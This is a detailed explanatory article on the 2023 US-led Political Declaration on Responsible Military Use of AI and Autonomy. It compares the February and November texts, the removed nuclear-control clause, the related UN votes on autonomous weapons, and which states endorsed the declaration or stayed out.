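# The November 2023 launch in New York of the Political Declaration on military AI

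## Where the declaration came from

On 13 November 2023 the United States hosted an event at United Nations headquarters in New York to begin implementing the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding measures for armed forces that develop or use AI. Forty-five other states had endorsed it by then, according to the U.S. State Department's announcement that day, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Until that year diplomats had discussed military AI almost entirely as a question of autonomous weapons. The declaration was an early attempt to get many governments to agree on how to handle all military uses of AI.

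The launch was an American diplomatic event, not an act of the UN, despite its venue. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, presented the declaration (The Japan Times, 2023). Ambassador Kimihiro Ishikane (2023), speaking for Japan, thanked her and Ambassador Wood for convening the meeting. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, had closed its annual session on 3 November, according to the yearbook of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

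### What kind of document it is

A state that ratifies a treaty takes on duties under international law, and other states can hold it legally responsible for a breach. A political declaration creates no such duties. Governments join one by publicly stating their support, usually without a vote in parliament, and a government that breaks its word risks embarrassing itself and irritating its partners. States can agree on a declaration faster than on a treaty, and they will often use it to make promises they would hesitate to write into law.

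In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) state explicitly that the declaration neither alters an endorsing state's legal obligations nor adds new ones. Both men work for the US defence establishment, and Steene helped to develop the text, so their commentary is more reliable on the drafters' intentions than on their mistakes. The fundamental principles of international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict) bind every state, so an attack that would be unlawful without AI is also unlawful with it, whether or not the attacking state has endorsed the declaration.

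The declaration covers "military AI capabilities". These include weapons, but also software that helps commanders make decisions, systems that combine intelligence data, and programs for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. Steene and Jenks insist that the phrase is not a euphemism for autonomous weapons. AI here means the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Autonomy is a matter of degree and involves a system that operates without further human intervention after someone activates it.

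### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Earlier talks had a much narrower subject, autonomous weapons. They began informally in 2014 among the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2016 these states set up a group of government experts, the CCW expert group, to continue the talks, and in 2019 the group produced eleven legally non-binding guiding principles. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision, as Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* explains.

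Countries disagree mainly over what the talks should lead to. By early 2023 more than 70 countries thought a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions was necessary, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for one. Austria, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Spain were among the states that had proposed negotiations, according to Shannon Bugos's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (Arms Control Association, 2023). In July 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The United States and several other military powers preferred non-binding guidance on how existing law applies to the new weapons. In May 2023 the United States and six partners (Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom) offered the expert group draft articles based on that approach. The group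 adopted neither these nor the competing proposals, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law.

*Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, shows how the need for consensus weakened the text at that session. The group's chair, Flávio Damico of Brazil, had drafted a rule that the people responsible for an autonomous weapon must be able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable it. The United States and the United Kingdom objected that international humanitarian law contains no such requirement. They raised the same objection to a provision that systems be sufficiently predictable, explainable and traceable, although both had adopted principles of that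 kind for their own forces. Russia opposed language on accountability, and India rejected a mechanism for investigating incidents. On prohibitions, the group ended up agreeing that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with the law, which Boulanin calls "rather tautological".

States that wanted a treaty could also pursue one through the General Assembly, which includes every UN member and can decide by vote instead of consensus. On 1 November 2023 the First Committee approved an Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained. The United States voted in favour. Boulanin reports that it did so on condition that the resolution refer to the CCW expert group as the main forum. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's future agenda and asked the secretary-general to gather states' views,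 but it did not open treaty negotiations.

The dispute is unsettled. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to open a path towards an international agreement on autonomous weapons, and that a majority favoured a binding one while the United States and Russia were reluctant. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* shows how far support had grown since early 2023, though the count comes from a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

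### Pentagon policy and NATO's principles

Most of the declaration's content came from rules that the US Department of Defense had already written for itself. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. Steene and Jenks trace the declaration's clause on bias directly to this principle. They explain the word "unintended" with the example of a program that screens candidates for promotion, which may favour people with language skills because the service wants more of them. The 2020 policy also calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour, and the declaration repeats this nearly word for word.

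A strategy and implementation pathway followed in June 2022, setting out how the department would put the principles into practice. Steene and Jenks cite it to explain the "appropriate care" that the declaration asks of personnel: staff should consider the risks of an AI project from the start and act to reduce them, while still developing AI at the pace the national defence strategy needs.

The third source, Directive 3000.09, is older than the other two and covers only weapons. The department first issued it in November 2012 and published an updated version on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the declaration was ready to show other governments. The directive applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and to semi-autonomous weapons. Designers must ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can exercise "appropriate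 levels of human judgment" over its use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces field them. Steene and Jenks cite these reviews as an example of the senior oversight that the declaration asks for in high-consequence applications.

Outsiders could not easily tell how much the reviews had achieved. In a critique of the updated directive, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic pointed out that high-level officials can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. They also found that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is, or who decides. A Pentagon spokesperson had said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. Asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual systems. So the United States was offering other countries,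 as a model of good practice, a procedure with no public record of use. The procedure may still have been sound, but other governments had little beyond the text to judge it by.

In October 2021, all 30 countries then in NATO agreed to principles of responsible use for AI in defence. The American Journal of International Law note describes these principles as substantially similar to the Pentagon's, and Just Security called them the first multinational policy framework on responsible AI. America's NATO allies had therefore accepted much of the declaration's substance more than a year before it became public.

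### The summit in The Hague

Jenkins unveiled the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands organised the summit, with South Korea as co-host, after the Dutch parliament decided in 2021 that the country should take a leading part in setting norms for military AI. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society, while meetings of the CCW expert group usually draw about 200 people. Eighty states took part in a closed session on the second day. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

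Jenkins told the summit that the United States approached military AI "from the perspective of responsible speed", meaning that efforts to gain the benefits of AI had to be combined with safe conduct and respect for the law of war. "We invite all states to join us," she said, according to VOA's *Nations Discuss Military AI Use* (2023). The version the State Department published that day, the February text, listed twelve practices. The United States had worked on it with a few other countries, Boulanin writes, but released it as an American document. Jenkins presented it as a possible focal point for cooperation and said the United States would keep seeking comments from others.

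According to the American Journal of International Law note, the one significant innovation in the February text, compared with earlier US and NATO documents on responsible AI, was a sentence on keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment jointly in 2022.

The summit also produced a "call to action", which is easy to confuse with the declaration because both appeared in the same city on the same day. The call was for states to continue a global dialogue on responsible military AI, share knowledge and develop national strategies. It contained little on what armed forces should do, whereas the declaration set out specific practices for states to commit to. Just Security noted that neither document refers to the other.

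China, the United States and most US allies joined the call to action. The list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including Palestine, Iraq and Zimbabwe, but not India, Brazil, South Africa or Israel. The 57 endorsements may not all reflect considered decisions, because the organisers circulated the final text late and, according to Boulanin, listed states as endorsers unless they opted out. China's endorsement also did not imply sympathy for the American text. At the summit, its representative, Jian Tan, urged countries to work through the United Nations and not to pursue "absolute military advantage and hegemony" through AI (Sterling, 2023, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, Reuters).

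### The first objections and the American reply

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons attacked the declaration within hours. Ousman Noor of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the effort to negotiate a treaty. The Arms Control Association, an independent group in Washington, called the proposal constructive but inadequate. Its senior fellow Michael Klare found the principles comprehensive and commendable but objected that nobody could readily enforce them. A state could endorse the declaration, claim to follow its principles and then "violate them with impunity". Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that the American proposal was a missed opportunity for leadership. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, judged the declaration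 a good step, provided that the United States worked with its allies to make it a reality.

The State Department responded in writing in March 2023 to questions from the trade publication Breaking Defense. It described the declaration and the work of the CCW expert group as complementary but independent, because the expert group deals with weapons while the declaration covers every military use of AI. It also said it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. In its view, negotiations would probably fail because states in the expert group still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. The department proposed that the group first clarify what international humanitarian law requires. It argued that states in favour of a treaty should also support this work, if only as an intermediate step, since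 any responsible treaty would need it.

The department was right about scope. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most military AI, including the decision-support software that may shape an attack long before anyone fires. No other document open to all states then offered specific practices for these systems. But this does not answer Klare's complaint, which applies to any non-binding text, however broad.

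The argument about timing is harder to assess. As predicted, the expert group struggled to agree on much at its May 2023 session, but the United States was one of the parties that disagreed. In Geneva it resisted a requirement that people be able to interrupt or disable an autonomous weapon, three months after proposing in The Hague that high-consequence systems should be "capable of being deactivated". Legal caution probably explains the difference, since a government can recommend a practice without wanting it in a document about what the law requires. Critics could fairly reply that this caution helped prevent a treaty.

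Noor's stronger charge, that the declaration would undermine the treaty effort, is difficult to test. But the United States and 163 other states voted for the Austrian resolution in November, which at least suggests that the declaration had not reduced support for the UN discussions.

American diplomats kept promoting the text over the following months. In August one of them told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that it would serve as a "launch pad for sustained dialogue among endorsing states". The United States had not yet announced any endorsing states when the note *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* appeared on 30 October.

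## What changed in the text

The United States published the February text alone, and other governments endorsed the declaration only after negotiating over its wording. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes most of the resulting changes to "haggling over individual words". Michael Depp, then an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, explains only one change in any detail, the deletion of the clause on nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks explain the wording of the November text paragraph by paragraph, but they don't discuss why it replaced the earlier wording. The reasons given below for most of the changes are therefore inferences.

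### Twelve practices, ten measures

Duke University's *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023) reproduces all twelve practices of the February text. The U.S. State Department's November text has ten measures, lettered A to J, followed by six commitments. The drafters deleted the practice on nuclear weapons and moved the one on continued discussions to the commitments. Each of the other ten has a direct successor, so no practices were merged, although *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (Kahn, 2024) describes the change as a consolidation.

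| Subject | February text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Law | "Effective steps", such as legal reviews, to ensure that forces use AI "only" in line with their legal obligations | B. "Appropriate steps", such as legal reviews; no "only"; states also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No equivalent |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" AI with high-consequence applications | C. No "all"; officials oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
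| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles for responsible AI | A. Adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Care by personnel | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | E. "Appropriate care" |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | D. "Proactive steps" |
| Methods, data and documentation | "Auditable" | F. "Transparent to and auditable by" relevant defence personnel |
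| Training | Enough understanding of a system to make judgments in context | G. The same, and to reduce the risk of automation bias |
| Defined uses | Explicit and well defined | H. Unchanged |
| Testing | Rigorous, across the life cycle, with monitoring of self-learning systems | I. The same, with monitoring as one possible method |
| Failures | Design in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to shut a system off | J. "Appropriate safeguards", with these abilities as examples |
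| Continued discussions | A practice, which included discussion of exports | Among the closing commitments; no mention of exports |

Depp was wrong about the last row when he wrote that the revision "completely abandoned" the commitment to keep discussing the practices and promoting them to others. He thought this sensible, since states that had signed would do both anyway. Under the November text, endorsing states "will" continue discussions among themselves and engage other countries to promote the measures. If anything, the promise to keep talking became firmer, because the February practice was only that states "should" do so. Depp may have compared the two lists and overlooked the commitments that follow them.

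### What became stronger

The opening paragraph now refers to a wider body of law. In the U.S. State Department's February version, it mentioned only international humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict. The November version first states that military use of AI "must be in compliance with applicable international law" and then mentions humanitarian law in particular. Armed forces also use AI in peacetime, for purposes such as surveillance, where other rules apply, including human rights law. The wider scope was not entirely new, because the February practice on legal reviews already covered states' obligations under international law as a whole. According to Steene and Jenks, "applicable" reflects that states have joined different treaties.

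The November text adds a sentence on protecting civilians. States should "consider" how AI could help them implement humanitarian law and better protect civilians, but they can satisfy this without using AI for either purpose. Steene and Jenks take better protection to mean protection beyond what the law requires. The addition was not necessarily a concession to humanitarian-minded governments. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* records that Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, had already argued in May 2023 that AI could help commanders avoid unintended engagements and reduce civilian casualties.

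Under the February text, states were to develop military AI with "auditable" methods, data sources and documentation. The text did not specify who would audit them, so a parliamentary committee or an ally could at least have argued that "auditable" included audits by them. The November text adds transparency, which Depp welcomed as a stronger commitment to accountability, but limits both transparency and auditing to a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not intend people outside a state's defence establishment to be able to inspect anything.

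Depp reads the change from "deliberate" to "proactive" steps on bias as a sign that states should deal with bias before it appears. A simpler explanation may be that the drafters replaced American wording with wording that the NATO allies had already accepted. Steene and Jenks quote "deliberate steps" from the Pentagon's 2020 principles and "proactive steps" from NATO's 2021 principles. The aim is still to "minimize" unintended bias, which Steene and Jenks consider impossible to eliminate.

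The most useful addition concerns automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. The February practice on training focused on understanding what a system can and cannot do. The November measure adds that this understanding should also reduce the risk that an operator or commander approves whatever the software proposes. Steene and Jenks describe the danger as agreeing "reflexively or thoughtlessly".

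### What became weaker

The clause on the care that personnel should exercise no longer mentioned "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the phrase, also used in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, still lacked a clear definition in June 2026, when a Senate committee tried to define it in a defence bill. The elements the committee listed included supervision by human operators, a means of stopping the system and records of how it selected its targets.

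The drafters have not publicly explained the deletion. Other governments may have been unwilling to adopt a contested American term while the CCW expert group was still arguing over human control of weapons. The phrase also fits awkwardly in a clause that covers payroll software. Human judgment remains in the measure on training, which is meant to enable people to make "appropriate context-informed judgments". But that measure covers preparing people to exercise judgment, whereas the February clause made exercising it part of the duty of care.

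Under the February text, states were also to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for responsible AI. The November text dropped "publish" and referred to "these principles", apparently the declaration's own. This is easier for a government with no military AI policy, since it can adopt the declaration's list instead of writing its own, but outsiders may have no national document against which to check a state's conduct. Endorsing states partly make up for this by committing to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, though each government decides what is appropriate.

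Senior officials no longer have to oversee "all" AI with high-consequence applications. The addition of "such" before "weapon systems" may matter as much. The February clause covered high-consequence applications "including, but not limited to, weapon systems", which suggests that weapons are high-consequence by definition. A government could read "such weapon systems" in the November clause as covering only the weapons it considers high-consequence. Steene and Jenks do not comment on the word, but they say the measure calls for more than the general supervision that ministers and generals give to a defence establishment. It applies to developing and deploying a system, while other measures govern its use.

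In the clause on legal compliance, states now take "appropriate" rather than "effective" steps, and the drafters removed the word "only" from the aim that forces will only use AI consistently with the law. These changes weaken the wording but don't permit anything the law forbids, because the law binds states whatever a political declaration contains. In a comment quoted in Duke University's article, Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of armed conflict, raised a different concern about the February text. Some of its "best practices", such as reviewing new weapons, were already legal duties, and governments might wrongly conclude that these were voluntary too. The November text doesn't include the caveat he suggested, though it calls the items "measures" instead of "best practices".

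The November text no longer mentions exports. The February version said that states' continued discussions would cover how to apply the practices when they sold military AI abroad. This was only a promise to talk, but no other part of the declaration dealt with what happens to a system after another country buys it. Neither Depp and Kahn nor Steene and Jenks mention the removal. Governments with arms industries had an obvious interest in dropping the passage, but there is no evidence that they asked for this.

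Under the February text, states were to "design and engineer" their military AI so that it could detect unintended consequences and someone could disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaved. Under the November text, they are to use "appropriate safeguards", with the same abilities given as examples. Steene and Jenks explain that safeguards should be stricter where failure would do more harm. The wording probably changed because a uniform design requirement would have treated a recruitment program like an armed drone. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space-launch vehicle's automatic self-destruct system, a safeguard that reacts faster than a person watching a screen could.

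The drawback of this flexibility is that the developer of a dangerous system can now argue that some other safeguard is good enough. The official summary, as Steene and Jenks quoted it on the day of the launch, still listed among the declaration's guidelines that high-consequence systems be "capable of being deactivated."

### The definitions

The general definition of AI stayed the same, but its examples changed. The February list ended with "taking action", according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. The November list ends with "generating recommendations", and a separate sentence explains that an AI application may guide a physical system or stay "purely in the digital realm". The November text also describes autonomy as a "spectrum", which the February definition did not.

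The November text also describes both concepts as "subject to a range of interpretations" and defines them only for the purpose of the declaration. This caution was probably deliberate, because a firm definition might have looked like an attempt to settle the CCW expert group's argument over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

### A tool that recommends targets

The November definition of AI explicitly mentions recommendations. For example, an army might have software that combines drone video with intercepted communications and ranks buildings by how likely they are to be enemy positions, so that a commander can decide what to strike. Both versions of the declaration cover this software, although it cannot attack anything and so is not an autonomous weapon.

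Much would be the same under either version. Lawyers would probably review the tool before use. Its developers would define its purpose, such as finding artillery positions in open country, and test it for that. If the army then wanted to use it in a city, the tool would need further testing, because both texts tie testing to well-defined uses. Senior officials would oversee its development and deployment, since a wrong recommendation could kill civilians. Under the November text they would first have to classify the tool as high-consequence, but it is hard to see how they could avoid it.

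The differences between the two texts appear once a commander starts using an AI model to identify targets. Kahn mentions reports that such models work almost 50 times faster than human teams, so the list of targets may grow faster than anyone can check it. Suppose the commander approves twenty strikes in an hour after a glance at each. Under the February text, a critic could object that this was not an "appropriate level of human judgment", and the army could reply that nobody had defined the term. Under the November text, the critic would ask whether the commander had exercised appropriate care and whether the army had trained its officers to resist automation bias. This is easier to investigate, because training leaves records. It is also easier for the army to answer without changing how it approves strikes, because a well-trained officer may still have only a few seconds per target.

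Under the November text, this army should also consider whether the same software could protect civilians, perhaps by flagging a hospital near a proposed target. Its own auditors should be able to trace the data behind a recommendation, but a foreign investigator has no such claim. If the software begins to mark schools as barracks, the army needs a suitable safeguard, which could be a shut-off or a second analyst who checks each recommendation. The government has no agreed discussion of exports to prepare for if it sells the software abroad. Neither version sets an acceptable error rate or a minimum review time, or requires the commander to verify each target independently.

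### The nuclear clause

The February text's second practice asked states to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the warnings and assessments a leader would rely on before giving the order, as well as carrying it out. The United States, Britain and France had used the same language in a paper they submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

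American officials valued the clause and kept promoting it. In September 2023, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, Bonnie Jenkins urged governments to accept it "even if they don't have nuclear weapons", because "just the norm is important" (VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*). The November text, released about six weeks later, omitted the clause and did not mention nuclear weapons at all.

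Depp's explanation is that many of the states that joined did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. To a government that wants to abolish these weapons, a rule about how to decide on their use can look like acceptance that someone may use them. Depp does not name the states or cite a source, but a later document fits his account. The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the clause almost word for word. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* shows that the Blueprint added the qualification "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which is the kind of reassurance that states with this objection would want.

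Depp found the omission understandable but regretted it. He argued that nuclear command and control is among the most consequential uses of AI and that the clause would have helped to restrain the states that signed. He wanted the United States to pursue the pledge elsewhere, above all with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council, and also with India, Pakistan and Israel. Kahn also called for a separate commitment among nuclear powers and thought it "could be an easy win".

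The immediate loss was probably smaller than Depp implied. The United States, Britain and France had already made the promise. Nordot reported that China and Russia had not endorsed the declaration by May 2024, and Depp noted that India, Pakistan and Israel had not signed. Keeping the clause would therefore have placed no new restraint on the nuclear-armed states that worried him most. It would have given the norm the backing of dozens of states without nuclear weapons, as Jenkins had wanted, but some of those states might then have refused to endorse the declaration.

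The pledge spread by other routes. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". China took part in the Seoul summit that September but did not sign the Blueprint, according to Fortune (2024). But two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

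This was an important step because China had accepted the principle directly with its main rival, but the commitment is narrower than the February 2023 clause. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, distinguishes from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications. A president could personally decide to launch because of a false warning from an AI system without either government breaking the commitment. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, adds that the statement did not define how the commitment should work in practice. It argues that, at a minimum, leaders need to know which assessments come from AI and have the time and authority to disregard them.

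By July 2026 all five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises had made some commitment to human control, and India and Pakistan had issued similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association. In its report to that year's NPT review conference, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing a president's decision, so the broader version remains US policy. The Senate committee's defence bill of June 2026 went further on one point and would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the bill's passage was uncertain and that it left out a proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

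## The event of 13 November and the states that joined

On 1 November 2023, twelve days before the launch in New York, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London during Britain's AI Safety Summit. She announced several American initiatives, including a new AI Safety Institute and draft rules on how federal agencies use AI. The White House fact sheet for her visit also reported that 31 states had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration. Until then, no government other than the United States had publicly endorsed it.

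The 31 states almost certainly endorsed the revised text, although the fact sheet described the declaration as one the United States had made in February and did not mention that the text had changed. Depp calls these states the original signatories of the new version. Australia announced on 3 November that it had joined, and its press release, the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (2023), uses the phrase "appropriate safeguards", which comes from the November text.

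It is less clear when the new wording became public. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives the date as 9 November. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* (2023) reports that the State Department posted its announcement on 1 November and further details on 9 November. But CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023), a Wired article on the think tank's website, already described the new measures in the week after the summit. The text may therefore have been available slightly before 9 November, and it was public at least four days before the event in New York.

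The U.S. State Department said that the United States and the 45 other states had come together "to launch the implementation" of the declaration. The event did not unveil the declaration or open it for signature. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, that 45 countries joined that Monday, but the White House had already named 31 of them on 1 November. The State Department expected implementation to consist of sharing best practices, exchanges between experts and "capacity-building", which means helping governments develop their own expertise. Its statement set no deadlines and created no new body. The endorsing states were to hold their first meeting early in 2024.

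### The event in New York

Jenkins convened the event with Robert Wood, a senior American diplomat at the UN. The State Department's statement does not name the speakers or describe a programme, and it is unclear how many of the 45 states sent a representative. The best first-hand source is the speech by Japan's ambassador, Ishikane. Other delegations may have spoken, but their speeches are not easy to find.

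Ishikane said that Japan "fully endorses" the declaration and that it "complements and reinforces" the work of the CCW expert group. He said AI should be "human-centric", extending what people can do without controlling them. He also said states should manage its risks throughout the life of a weapon, train the people who use or oversee it, and involve other groups, especially the developers of the technology. The declaration already covers risk and training, but it gives companies no role.

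Some of Ishikane's other remarks also went further than the text. To build confidence between states, he called for governments to disclose more about their AI strategies, policies and military applications, whereas the November text lets each government decide what information is appropriate to release. He also welcomed the American, British and French pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control and urged the other nuclear-armed states to match it, although the drafters had just removed that commitment from the declaration. Japan apparently saw the document as a starting point, since Ishikane looked forward to "additional norms and basic principles" developing from it.

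The November launch at UN headquarters was separate from the First Committee's annual session, which had begun on 2 October, according to UNODA, and closed ten days before the launch. The committee's report on the largest item on its agenda, the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (2023), is dated three days before the launch.

### The vote on autonomous weapons

The committee had voted on the Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons, draft L.56, on 1 November, the same day as Harris's announcement in London. The verbatim record, the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), lists five votes against it, from Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

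The United States was among the 164 states that voted for the resolution. Its delegate, Storsve, said that the report the resolution requested from the secretary-general could help the CCW expert group, but that the United States did not support "a parallel process" on autonomous weapons.

This position was in some tension with the American plans for the declaration. The United States opposed a second forum for autonomous weapons while setting up its own forum for military AI, which includes such weapons. To manage the overlap, the November text states that endorsing states will promote the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" elsewhere.

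Russia's delegate, Belousov, said that the resolution was meant to undermine the expert group. He also complained that it focused on the risks of autonomous weapons and left out their advantages, such as making fewer errors than human operators. American officials had made a similar argument about military AI in general. But Russia opposed any binding instrument or moratorium, while the United States said only that negotiations would be premature.

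The voting record and the State Department's list suggest that few governments saw the resolution and the declaration as alternatives. Of the 45 states on the list, 43 voted for the resolution. Türkiye abstained, and Kosovo is not a member of the UN. Austria, which led the resolution, had also endorsed the declaration by 13 November. Endorsing the declaration therefore did not prevent states from supporting work on autonomous weapons at the UN. The declaration may still have harmed the campaign for a treaty, because voting for a report commits a government to very little. The resolution also had much wider support, with votes from 120 states that had not endorsed the declaration by its launch.

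The full General Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *国連、「AI兵器」で初の総会決議 議論加速へ、152カ国賛成* (2023). The United States again voted in favour.

### The 45 states

The table lists the states named in the State Department's statement of 13 November, divided by whether they were already on the White House list of 1 November.

| Region | On the list of 1 November | Added by 13 November |
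|---|---|---|
| European Union | Belgium, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden | Austria, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Slovakia |
| Rest of Europe, Türkiye and the Caucasus | Albania, Georgia, Iceland, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia, United Kingdom | Armenia, San Marino, Türkiye |
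| Africa | Liberia, Malawi, Morocco | Libya |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Japan, Singapore | South Korea |
| North America | Canada | None |

Fourteen states joined between the two dates, including the Netherlands and South Korea, the hosts of the first REAIM summit. Neither government has explained the delay, but it lasted less than two weeks, so the reason may have been only slow paperwork.

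Every EU member except Poland had now joined. Poland probably did not object to the American approach, because it had co-sponsored the American draft articles in the CCW expert group earlier that year. No state from South Asia or from the UN's Latin American and Caribbean group had joined. Kahn's January 2024 statement that the endorsing states came from all five UN regional groups was therefore not yet true at the launch.

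Of the 45 states on the November list, 28 belonged to NATO, five more belonged to the EU, and Australia, Japan and South Korea were American treaty allies. The other nine were Armenia, Georgia, Kosovo, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Morocco, San Marino and Singapore. Singapore has a technologically advanced military, but most of the others were unlikely to be leading developers of military AI. A State Department official later told Breaking Defense that the list of endorsing states was "not a US-NATO 'usual suspects' list". The official was describing a longer list from March 2024, and the claim would have been harder to defend in November.

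### Why the published totals differ

News reports and official accounts from that month give at least six different totals, mainly because some include the United States and others do not. For 1 November, the White House counted 31 other states, and Steene and Jenks counted 32 with the United States. The Wired article included the United States in its total of 31, leaving "30 other nations", and DailyAI gave the same figure. Both were wrong, because the White House list names 31 states besides the United States.

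On 13 November, 46 states had endorsed the declaration, including the United States. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Pentagon news story posted on a military website on 22 November, reported that the State Department had announced 47 endorsing states the week before, one more than the launch total. Another state may have joined just after the launch, which is plausible because Kahn counted 49 by January. But Vergun does not name the extra state, so the figure could also be an error.

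### The states that stayed out

China and Russia were the most important absentees. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, acknowledged in January 2024 that neither was taking part, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024). Most explanations for their absence come from outside observers.

Analysts cited by Wang thought that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. This partly fits the REAIM summit in February, where China's representative urged countries to work through the UN. But China abstained when the First Committee voted on a UN process on autonomous weapons, so a preference for the UN cannot be the whole explanation. DailyAI suggested that China and Russia objected more to the declaration's American authorship than to its content. This is speculation, but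 it is consistent with China having signed both the REAIM call to action and the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI risks from Britain's AI Safety Summit.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, argued in C4ISRNET that China would accept only non-binding documents, and only on its own terms. She thought China and Russia were very unlikely to join any American-led effort in that political climate. China was still willing to discuss AI directly with the United States, and President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California in the week of the launch. Marijan, writing before the meeting, mentioned an expected agreement that would apparently ban AI in drones and in nuclear command and control, but the two leaders agreed only to hold talks on AI.

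Russia had not been welcome at either the REAIM summit or the British one. Marijan wrote that Russia would not have signed even a voluntary document, because it wanted no regulation of emerging technologies, "binding or nonbinding". This slightly overstates Russia's opposition, since at the First Committee Belousov spoke approvingly of the CCW expert group's eleven guiding principles, which are non-binding and which Russia had helped to adopt by consensus. Russia seems to accept voluntary principles in a forum where it has a veto, but the declaration did not give it one.

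India's absence has attracted less comment. Breaking Defense attributed it to the country's independent foreign policy, which years of American efforts to build defence ties had not changed. India had also stayed out of the REAIM call to action and voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, so the American initiative was not the only one it rejected.

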